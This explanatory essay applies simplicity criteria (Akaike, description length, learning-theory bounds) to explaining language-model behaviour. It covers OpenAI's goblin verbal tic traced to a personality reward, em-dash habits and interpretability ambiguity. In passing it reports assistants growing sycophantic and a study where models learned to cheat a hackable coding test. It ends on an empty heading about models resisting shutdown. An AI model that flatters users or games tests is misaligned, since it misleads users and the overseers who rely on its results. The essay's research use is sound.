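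With 52 agreements in 100 trials, adjusting the rate raises the log-likelihood by only 0.08. This is less than the penalty of 1 for the extra parameter, so Akaike's criterion favours keeping the rate at one half. It favours the adjusted rate once there are 58 agreements. The Bayesian information criterion sets the penalty per parameter at half the natural logarithm of the sample size, or 2.3 for 100 trials, and favours the adjusted rate once there are 61 agreements.

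With 59 agreements in 100 trials, Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian criterion lead to different choices. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober hold that such conflicts are only apparent, because Akaike's criterion is meant to find the model that predicts accurately and the Bayesian one to find the model that is probably true. On this view, we could use the rate 0.59 to predict the next 100 trials and still doubt that the rule is better than a coin toss. Thomas Kuhn was more pessimistic and thought that how much weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

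In 1994, Forster and Sober made Akaike's result well known among philosophers and argued that simplicity matters because it helps us predict. The best-fitting curve in a large family always fits the old data at least as well as the best curve in a smaller family inside it, but it also follows more of the noise. Sober (2026) writes in *Ockham's Razor* that scientists can make a theory fit perfectly by making it complex enough, but that such theories often predict new data badly. This is a reason to prefer fewer parameters even if nature is complicated.

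The same argument applies to choosing between a shared explanation and separate ones. Suppose an update raised an assistant's agreement with users on ten topics. One explanation uses a single parameter for the rise on all ten, and another uses a separate parameter for each topic. The second has nine more parameters, so it is better by Akaike's criterion only if it raises the log probability of the data by more than 9. With 2,000 replies, the Bayesian criterion requires a rise of about 34.

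This works only when we can write the rival explanations as families with parameters to count. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reports a consensus that the lessons for science in general are limited. For example, we cannot use Akaike's criterion to show why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Many explanations of model behaviour also have no obvious parameters, since they are stated as sentences.

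### Counting bits

We can use description length to weigh a rule's fit against its complexity. Suppose we want to send a colleague a model's yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 prompts that the colleague already has. We can list the verdicts, which takes 1,000 bits if yes and no are equally common, or we can send a rule that predicts them, followed by corrections for its errors. The best rule is the one that minimizes the combined length of the rule and the corrections.

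To count the bits in a rule, we need a language for writing rules. Suppose each condition specifies one of 32 features of the prompt (5 bits), one of 16 thresholds (4 bits) and whether the feature must be above or below the threshold (1 bit). A condition then takes 10 bits. Rule A predicts "yes" when two conditions both hold and "no" otherwise, so it takes 20 bits. It is wrong on 10% of the prompts.

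An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. For rule A, each of the 900 correct predictions takes 0.152 bits to confirm and each of the 100 errors takes 3.32 bits to correct. Together these take 469 bits, and the whole message takes 489.

Rule B adds five exception clauses to rule A. Each clause has two conditions, so it takes 20 bits to state, and it reverses the prediction wherever both hold. Rule B errs on only 8% of the prompts, which reduces the corrections to 402 bits, but stating the rule takes 120 bits, for a total of 522. Rule A is the better choice because its total is lower, even though it makes more errors.

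| Message | Bits for the rule | Errors | Total for 1,000 verdicts | Total for 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of verdicts | 0 | none | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule A | 20 | 10% | 489 | 4,710 |
| Rule B | 120 | 8% | 522 | 4,142 |

If both error rates stay the same for 10,000 verdicts, rule B has the shorter total description by 568 bits. Each exception clause still adds 20 bits, but it now removes about 40 errors instead of 4. The two rules have equal totals at about 1,500 verdicts.

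The exceptions may instead fit chance features of the first 1,000 prompts and correct no errors in the next 9,000. Rule B then errs on 9.8% of all 10,000 prompts, its message grows to about 4,746 bits, and rule A remains better. More data therefore help to separate exceptions that reflect the model's behaviour from those that reflect the sample.

An exception clause is an auxiliary assumption, an extra claim added to an explanation to fit a case it did not predict. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, holds that explanations of a machine-learning model should not posit ad hoc facts just to fit a particular outcome. Choosing rules by description length is more lenient, since we can keep any exception that saves more bits than it takes to state.

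The essay *Occam's Razor* proposes that each extra bit in an explanation should at least double the probability of the data. Suppose six coin flips give HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to show exactly that sequence makes the result 64 times more probable than the hypothesis of a fair coin does. But stating the sequence takes six bits, which cancels the advantage because 2⁶ = 64. This rule also connects description length with the Bayesian argument, since choosing the shortest message amounts to giving each rule a prior probability that halves with every bit needed to state it.

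A score in bits also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. If rule B's exceptions cover the few prompts on which a model approves fraudulent payments, a bank should want those exceptions even with 1,000 verdicts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the razor's broader relevance to decision making "obscure". That seems right unless the score gives more weight to the most harmful errors.

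### A reason that does not assume a simple world

Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against the common claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true, other things being equal. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a notebook page, says that experience flatly contradicts this claim, but favours the philosopher Kevin Kelly's idea that starting from simple theories brings inquiry to the truth faster.

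Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity relies on what we can guarantee about a rule. If we fix one rule in advance and test it on 1,000 random prompts, there is at least a 95% chance that its observed error is within 4.3 percentage points of its true error. But if we search many rules for the one with the fewest errors, we are likely to choose one that was lucky on those prompts. We therefore need a margin that holds for every rule in the search at once. For rules written in bits, a standard margin is

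√[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)],

where ℓ is the rule's length in bits, m is the number of prompts and δ is the chance of failure that we accept.

With 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the margin is 9.4 points for rule A and 20.8 for rule B, so we can guarantee that rule A's true error is below about 19% and rule B's below about 29%. With 10,000 prompts, the limits fall to 13.0% and 14.6%. Rule B gives the shorter message at that point, but rule A still has the better guarantee because the margin allows for the worst case. Rule B would need about 33,000 prompts to have the better guarantee.

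Some families contain infinitely many rules, so we cannot simply give each rule a length in bits. Statistical learning theory instead measures the flexibility of the whole family by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. A family of sine waves with one adjustable parameter would look very simple if we counted parameters, but its VC dimension is infinite. For any number of cases, we can choose the cases so that each possible pattern is matched by some wave in the family. Sterkenburg therefore ties simplicity to flexibility, which is parsimony by constraints.

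The argument is that if we want such guarantees while searching a rich collection of rules, we have to divide the collection into families and penalize the flexible ones more heavily. This is a good strategy even when the truth is complicated. Sterkenburg admits that the argument is not conclusive, because no theorem shows that every other method would lack comparable guarantees.

The guarantees also hold only if we choose the families of rules and their complexity penalties before seeing the data. Otherwise, a researcher could take a complicated rule that fits the results perfectly, put it in a family of its own and give it a penalty near zero. The formula would then select that rule, but the guarantees would no longer apply. Forster and Sober described a similar difficulty in 1994.

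### The language in which we write rules

Rule A's total description was 33 bits shorter than rule B's in a language where each exception takes 20 bits to encode. If the language had a short code for the features that the exceptions use, so that each exception took only 10 bits, rule B would need 472 bits and would have the shorter description. Neither language is the correct one. Sterkenburg concludes that description length is not a robust measure of how simple an individual rule is.

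English is an especially misleading language for measuring a rule's complexity. The essay *Occam's Razor* quotes the writer Robert Heinlein's reply to people who want the simplest explanation: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short only because listeners already know a great deal about witches. It also doesn't shorten the description of the data, because someone who explains a sequence of coin tosses this way still has to send the whole sequence.

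The rule "the assistant wants to be liked" is short because it leaves out which replies someone who wanted to be liked would give. We have to add those details to get predictions from the rule, so they should count toward its complexity.

Switching between general programming languages changes the totals by a bounded amount, which partly answers the objection. A rule in one language can be translated into another by adding an interpreter, a program of fixed length that lets the second language run code written in the first. Suppose the bound is 200 bits. With 100,000 verdicts and unchanged error rates, rule B leads by about 6,600 bits, so no such translation can reverse the result. With 1,000 verdicts, only 33 bits separate the rules, so the bound does not rule out a reversal.

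For small samples, all we can do is choose the language before looking at the data. This prevents us from designing one in which our favourite rule is short, though it doesn't make the language the right one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that the choice expresses background knowledge about which structures are natural. For example, someone who studies refusals might give short codes to the topic of a request and the harm it could do, and a long code to the number of commas.

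### Models with many parameters

Modern machine learning seems to contradict the case for penalising complexity. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with curves fitted to noisy data from a degree-three polynomial. A degree-one curve is too stiff, a degree-three curve predicts well, and a degree-twenty curve follows the noise and predicts badly. But a degree-1,000 curve predicts well again. In this pattern, called double descent, prediction error falls, rises, and then falls again as parameters are added.

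The usual explanation for double descent is that the fitting procedure adds its own constraints. When many curves pass through all the points, common procedures tend to settle on a smooth one, even when smoothness isn't an explicit requirement. The model's effective flexibility can then be much lower than its number of parameters suggests. Double descent is therefore strong evidence against measuring complexity by counting parameters, but weaker evidence against penalising flexibility. Dubova and colleagues add that we don't yet know how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

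Predicting a language model's output isn't enough to explain it. A second large network trained to imitate the model might predict its output very well without helping us understand it.

### When simplifying helps and when it misleads

How well a simple model predicts depends mostly on whether its simplifying assumptions are true. Dubova and colleagues cite studies of criminal reoffending and of the futures of children in fragile families, where there is little evidence that complex models predict better than models with a few important variables. Simplicity also helps when data are scarce or noisy, because the details of a complicated relationship may be impossible to detect.

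A model built on a false assumption can show patterns that do not exist. In an example from Dubova and colleagues, the estimated relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Leaving these out makes the model simpler, but anyone who used it to explain prices could get even the direction of the relationship wrong.

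Simplicity does not protect against systematic errors in the data. McIntyre (2026) argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that, for philosophers' intuitions, parsimony mitigates noise but not bias. The same applies to the labels on a model's replies. If the labelling program wrongly marks every long reply as flattering, "the new version flatters more" may be a simple rule that fits the labels perfectly but is false. A penalty on complexity will not remove this rule, because the error behind it is also simple.

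A wrong simplification can also spoil the experiments that follow. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation of scientific communities that held oversimplified models and improved them step by step. Some communities chose experiments to confirm their current models, to refute them or to decide between rivals, while others chose at random. In every setting tested, choosing at random led to more informative models that predicted better.

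Something similar could easily happen in research on sycophancy. A developer who believes that a model's agreement depends only on the topic will keep testing new topics and may never vary who makes the claim. Yet in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, models shifted further towards a professor's suggestion than towards an unreliable stranger's. The simulation suggests keeping part of every test for prompts chosen without the current rule in mind. It does not show that random prompts are always best, because its simulated scientists started from wrong models.

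Dubova and colleagues propose that researchers first fit a complex model that makes few assumptions and then compress it into a simpler one, instead of the usual practice of starting with a simple model and adding to it. They cite evidence that compressed models can match the accuracy of the originals and capture more structure than simple models fitted directly to the data. In one study, psychologists fitted a machine-learning model to about 40 million human moral decisions and used it to refine simpler theories of moral judgement.

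To estimate how much rule A leaves out, we could train a flexible predictor of the assistant's verdicts on every feature of the prompt that we can measure. If the predictor is right 91% of the time on new prompts and rule A is right 90% of the time, there may be little left to find with those features. If the predictor reaches 98%, rule A leaves something out, and we can look for it in the cases where the two disagree. But a flexible predictor needs many examples, and with only 200 prompts it may do worse than rule A.

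Sterkenburg cites Dubova and colleagues without disputing their proposal, and the two positions are compatible. Statistical learning theory allows us to search a very rich collection of rules as long as we penalize flexibility during the search. Compression also requires a measure of complexity, because we have to decide how far to compress and how much accuracy to give up.

### Accuracy against simplicity in interpretability

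Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for causal explanations inside neural networks, face the same decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, listed explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They drew on four philosophical accounts of explanation and defined most of the virtues mathematically. Accuracy, for example, is the probability an explanation gives to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that were not available at the time.

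In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, accuracy alone does not make an explanation good. For any input, we can list every calculation the network performed to produce its output. They count this list as a valid explanation, because it is perfectly accurate, identifies causes and can be tested. They don't count it as a good one, because it is as complicated as the network, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new.

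They consider three virtues most important for choosing between valid explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity.

In bits, this is the description length with its sign reversed. For 1,000 verdicts, rule B is easy to vary in this sense, because deleting any one of its exceptions shortens the message by about 6 bits. The condition is weaker than having the shortest possible message, since it compares an explanation only with slight variations of it.

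Accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing explanations on a curve called a Pareto frontier. An explanation lies on the curve if no rival is better on one measure without being worse on the other. If rules A and B are the only candidates, both lie on it. A third rule that took 60 bits to state and erred on 11% of prompts would not, because rule A is both shorter and more accurate. The curve only eliminates bad explanations. The rest can be ranked by description length, and the ranking depends on how much data there is.

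To plot a rule's fit against its complexity, we need a way to measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, a "feature" of a network may count as one entity but take thousands of numbers to specify.

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually measure the simplicity of such a description by counting the features active at once, which leaves out the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

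Another method turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain amount, and measures complexity by the computation needed to check the proof. A good explanation guarantees high accuracy with a short proof. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that defining simplicity is still an open question for interpretability. Until researchers agree on a measure, "the simplest explanation of this behaviour" can mean different things under different methods, so researchers who use the phrase should state how they measured simplicity.

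### Checks before accepting a rule

We can check a rule by comparing it with a trivial baseline, and answer length is often a good one. Suppose we have 500 pairs of replies, one from each version of an assistant. The rule "the more flattering reply comes from the new version" is right for 70% of the pairs, but "the longer reply comes from the new version" is right for 68%. The flattery rule saves only about 11.5 bits more than the length rule over all 500 pairs, so the length rule is the better choice if the flattery rule adds 12 or more bits of complexity.

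Flattery and length may also be two measures of one change, since compliments make a reply longer. We can test this by looking only at pairs of roughly equal length. If the more flattering reply still comes from the new version 70% of the time, flattery helps predict the version in a way that length does not. If the figure falls to about 50%, flattery probably predicted the version only because more flattering replies tended to differ in length.

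Simple methods can outperform elaborate ones in interpretability too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite AxBench, a 2025 test of ways to steer language models, whose title includes the phrase "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

A second check is to test the rule on held-out prompts, which we set aside before looking for rules. With 1,000 of them, the margin of 4.3 points applies to any rule we fixed beforehand, whether it is 20 bits long or 20,000. If we have plenty of prompts, held-out testing can largely replace a complexity penalty, and Sterkenburg notes that it may then be the better choice. A penalty is more useful when prompts are scarce, and it also keeps rules short enough to understand, which testing for accuracy does not do.

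Held-out prompts become less useful as we reuse them. If we try 20 rules on the same 1,000 prompts and keep the best, the margin of error grows to 5.8 points. Revising rules in response to the results increases it further, by an amount that is hard to calculate. The held-out prompts must also differ in substance from those used to build the rule. If a developer writes ten paraphrases of each question, all ten should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a rule can score well by fitting questions it was built on. Even a perfect test gives little evidence of how well a rule works for users whose prompts come from a different source.

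We also have to fix the measure of complexity in advance. Before looking at the replies, we can write down which features a rule may use, how much complexity each condition adds and how much we care about each kind of error. People often think of a better feature halfway through, and we can use it, but we should then score the new rule on prompts collected after the change and count the feature towards the rule's complexity.

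## Tracing a verbal habit to one cause in training

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, usually in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a training reward. It covers the case from the first complaints to the fixes, so we can check which explanations each piece of evidence ruled out.

### Complaints and word counts

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check.

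Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit could still have been rare, since a rise from 4 to 11 uses per million replies is also a 175% increase. The forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes trying for about an hour in April 2026 to get the word from GPT models in simple chats, without success. Someone testing a few hundred prompts could easily have concluded there was no habit to explain.

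The researcher proposed the two words after noticing them, which makes a chance finding more likely. A word count also can't distinguish a verbal tic from a month in which more users asked about goblins. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. But when GPT-5.4 arrived in March 2026, the company and its users noticed an even bigger rise. This second rise was better evidence of a real change because the words had already been chosen.

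### Where the mentions clustered

OpenAI then looked at which settings the goblin mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, nerdy mentor and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

To compare the rates, imagine a million responses with 300 mentions. Nerdy accounts for 25,000 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, or 8 mentions per 1,000 responses. The other 975,000 responses contain 100 mentions, or about 0.1 per 1,000. The ratio does not depend on the totals we imagine:

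(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78.

A Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as another response, on average.

If the models had picked up the word because goblins had become more popular on the internet, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to spread more evenly across settings. With a perfectly even spread, Nerdy would have produced about 7 or 8 of the 300 mentions instead of 200. If a playful prompt brings out whatever playful words are in fashion, that might explain why the word was "goblin" and not "dragon", but the setting would still account for most of the difference in rates.

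Outsiders had other theories. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a Hacker News forum discussion, one person suggested a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-made, but a watermark that appeared mostly in 2.5% of responses would be nearly useless. Another pointed out that engineers use "goblin" and "gremlin" for hidden bugs, but engineering slang should not depend so heavily on the chosen personality. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected further guesses, including that the people who rated responses for OpenAI liked goblins. The clustering does not rule this out, because raters may have liked them most in playful replies.

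The clustering also does not show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more often, or the system prompt may have produced the mentions of goblins without any special reward.

### From the setting to the reward

OpenAI suspected its training for personalities because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

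The outputs being compared came from the same task, so a fondness for fantasy games among Nerdy users can't explain the difference. The 76.2% figure is harder to judge because OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 showing the preference. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would show the preference about 1.3% of the time. With ten such rewards to check, at least one would do this well by chance about 12.5% of the time. The result is more convincing because the reward that stood out belonged to the setting where the mentions had clustered.

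The audit does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the playful style that came with it. One could find out by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same output and scoring it again. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". The test changed only the order, to "Y, not X", and scored both versions with five reward models, networks that predict how good a response is. For uses that were correct but unnecessary, three of the five scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. OpenAI reports no such test for goblins. If its reward favoured playful imagery in general, removing the goblins might only have led the model to use another image.

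### Mentions outside the Nerdy personality

The rule "the Nerdy prompt makes the model mention goblins" did not explain a third of the mentions. Some of these needed no special explanation, since people ask for stories about goblins. But OpenAI also found that during training, as mentions rose in outputs with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only to outputs with the prompt.

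For example, mentions might have risen from 3 to 9 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 0.04 to 0.12 without it. Both rates triple, so the first stays 75 times as high as the second. The habit could therefore spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one personality. Tripling a small probability adds the same amount to its logarithm whatever its starting value, so training seems to have made the words more likely in general, on top of the effect of the prompt.

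OpenAI proposes that reusing the model's outputs in training then reinforced the habit. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words. The model produced these words more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but it did not measure how much they added to the habit.

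Spread through training extends the first explanation and adds little to its description length, because it starts from the same reward. It accounts for the same words appearing in other settings and for the two rates rising together. If we attributed the remaining third of the mentions to internet slang instead, we would need another reason why those mentions rose in proportion to the Nerdy ones.

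Developers may have to remove the words from the fine-tuning data as well as remove the reward, because a model can still learn them from the data after the reward is gone. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. A rule about training allows for these mentions, where a rule about the prompt would have predicted few, although it doesn't predict how many to expect.

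### Other creatures, and frogs

Further searches found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics. This fits a reward for creature metaphors better than a reward for one particular word. But nobody had predicted the list, and the explanation does not account for why it includes pigeons but not, say, badgers.

Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so anyone applying a rule about all animal words would have wrongly attributed many ordinary answers about frogs to the reward. Wu and colleagues warn that raw frequency is not enough to identify a tic, because some text needs to repeat a word. The better target is a creature that the conversation gives no reason to mention. OpenAI's main figures for goblins and gremlins are plain counts, which include mentions that the conversation did call for.

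### What the fixes tested

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users moved to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking did drop, and OpenAI attributes this to the retirement. The drop confirms that the personality setting mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the prompt and how much from the reward.

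OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public before OpenAI had explained the habit. Like the edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, it did not change the model's weights.

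OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained after the changes. Even if such a model stopped mentioning goblins, we would not know whether removing the reward or filtering the data was the cause. A filter that deletes creature words from the training data would make them less frequent in the output, whatever had caused the habit.

### How strong the explanation is

The explanation is best supported by a prediction that could have failed. If the habit was spreading from Nerdy training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt should have risen along with mentions under it, and they did. By contrast, OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy reward by searching through the evidence, and added the reuse of outputs to explain a spread it already knew about.

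It is also unclear when the habit began. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year before OpenAI's explanation, which would be well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier, but doesn't say when it began training the Nerdy personality. If the first goblins came before that training, the reward amplified a habit that something else had started. We also don't know why the reward favoured creatures.

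OpenAI could settle much of this by training four copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward and whether their fine-tuning data include outputs from earlier models. If the reward is the origin, goblins should stay rare in the copy that has neither. The other copies would show how much the reward and the earlier outputs each contribute alone, and whether they strengthen each other. Repeating the runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

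Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did something similar with small open models. They fine-tuned the models on replies that always mentioned a goblin, and measured how often the word then appeared under the training prompt and under others. The results are averages over three prompts used in the second stage:

| Training on goblin replies | Mentions under the second-stage prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
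|---|---|---|
| First stage only, with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only, with a particular system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a particular prompt hardly spread the habit to other prompts unless the model had already learned it without one. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model under only the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with that sentence than with other prompts. A habit therefore does not automatically spread beyond the playful personality it was trained under. These results make the reuse of outputs look more important, since it could have put goblins into examples that had no Nerdy prompt.

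The comparison with OpenAI is loose, because these models were small and learned by imitating examples. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a test that the model could cheat, cheating did spread to other prompts. The cheating rate was 49.8% under the training prompt and between 41.8% and 54.7% under three others. However, the training prompt described an expert programmer rather than a playful character. Nobody has published a retraining experiment that would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

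Even if the explanation is entirely right, it does not predict most other features of the models' prose, such as a reply's length, correctness or punctuation. OpenAI came across the tic while investigating a complaint that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. It traced the tic to a reward used in training, but does not report that the same reward caused the overfamiliarity.

### Dashes and favourite words

There is no agreed explanation for why language models use so many em dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of machine-written text. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, says that GPT-3.5 did not use them, whereas GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. Goedecke's preferred explanation is that companies began training on scanned print books, many of them from around 1900, when writers used more dashes. But by Goedecke's figures, those books have only about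 30% more dashes than modern prose, so even training on nothing else would not fully explain a tenfold increase. Goedecke admits that the explanation is largely speculation.

Another possibility is that people who rate responses prefer dashes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* that the company had added more dashes because users liked them. His statement is direct evidence about OpenAI's models, but it doesn't explain why other companies' models use dashes too. Goedecke tested the narrower idea that raters in Africa brought the habit from their local English. Dashes made up only 0.022% of words in a collection of Nigerian English, about a tenth of the usual rate in English, which is strong evidence against that idea.

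*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models' use of dashes comes from Markdown, a way of formatting web text that uses hyphens for lists and dividing lines. On this account, models learn from such text to mark boundaries with dashes, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-5.4 used 1.43, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

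When Freeburg told the models to avoid Markdown, GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 dashes per 1,000 words, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 9.09 to 0.19. The theory can explain both results by differences in post-training. Freeburg acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test, because a high rate counts as amplification and a low rate as suppression. The theory traces dashes to a single origin, but it is not parsimonious when judged by how much it constrains the possible results.

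Freeburg's evidence that the tendency exists before post-training is also weak. A base Llama model produced four dashes in 8,186 words, and its post-trained version produced none in 9,241. If both models had the same underlying rate and the dashes occurred independently, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) does not settle the cause but suggests edited prose in the training data, rewards for setting ideas off clearly, or both.

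Researchers have made more progress in tracing the cause of overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) listed possible causes, including human feedback and sampling settings, but found it hard to determine how much each contributed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) then compared a base Llama model with its post-trained version. When continuing scientific abstracts, the base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times.

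Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with more of the words that post-training had boosted. In 4,039 ratings, people chose that version 52.4% of the time. This supports human feedback as a cause, because a small preference can become a large one in training. But when that version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest relative increase, people chose it only 46.6% of the time. The explanation therefore fits "nuanced" poorly, perhaps because people had learned to dislike the word.

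It is also unclear why raters would prefer such words. Goedecke attributes "delve" to African English, but Juzek and Ward say follow-up work has not supported this. They suggest that raters' age might matter, or that people skimming unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality.

Some habits may have more than one cause. Peng and colleagues found that five commercial models used the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers did. In open models, supervised fine-tuning and later preference training both tended to make it more frequent. OpenAI could narrow down the source of the goblin references because most of them came from one personality with its own reward. Outsiders studying dashes have no comparable cluster to start from, and they can't inspect the rewards companies used.

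## Separating explanations that fit the same behaviour

Old books in the training data, raters' tastes and Markdown could each account for some of the dashes in models' prose, and we can't find out which does by counting more dashes. Weighing fit against complexity helps little if the explanations fit equally well and are about equally simple. We need an observation that they predict differently. If a result has a probability of 0.9 under one explanation and 0.3 under another, seeing it shifts the odds between them by a factor of three, but if the probability is 0.9 under both, the odds don't change.

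### Many explanations of one small network

Looking inside a network can still leave us with more than one explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each piece computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this leads to a unique answer. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

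One study of a network that computes XOR found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same output, but the neurons have different roles in each.

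The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match passed only if it still held when they changed the neurons' activity, which is a stricter test than comparing outputs. Even so, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had even more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which was right, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different account. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this because a network trained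 on more tasks has less spare capacity.

Whether we need a unique explanation depends on what it is for. Any of the 45,543 explanations would do for predicting the output. But someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to know which neurons to change, and those differ across the 85 circuits. These results come from toy networks. Language models may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has shown that they do.

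One widely used test checks whether a network is running a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables, then change the activity and check whether the output changes as it would if the algorithm were running. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm for a task passes perfectly on any network that solves the task.

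The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. It requires that no layer of the network loses information about the input, that every layer has some activity that leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activity, perform the algorithm's computation itself and pick the activity that produces the right output.

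The experiments, unlike the theorem, included networks that could not do the task. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, a good language model continues with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that works this out from the order of the names. With their most complicated maps, the algorithm matched untrained models, whose weights were still random, 100% of the time. The much simpler linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

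Sutter and colleagues scored the maps on held-out examples, so held-out testing alone does not catch this problem. A better check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the fit is no evidence of what the trained one has learned. We should also include the map in the explanation's description length, though they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

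### Models that resist shutdown

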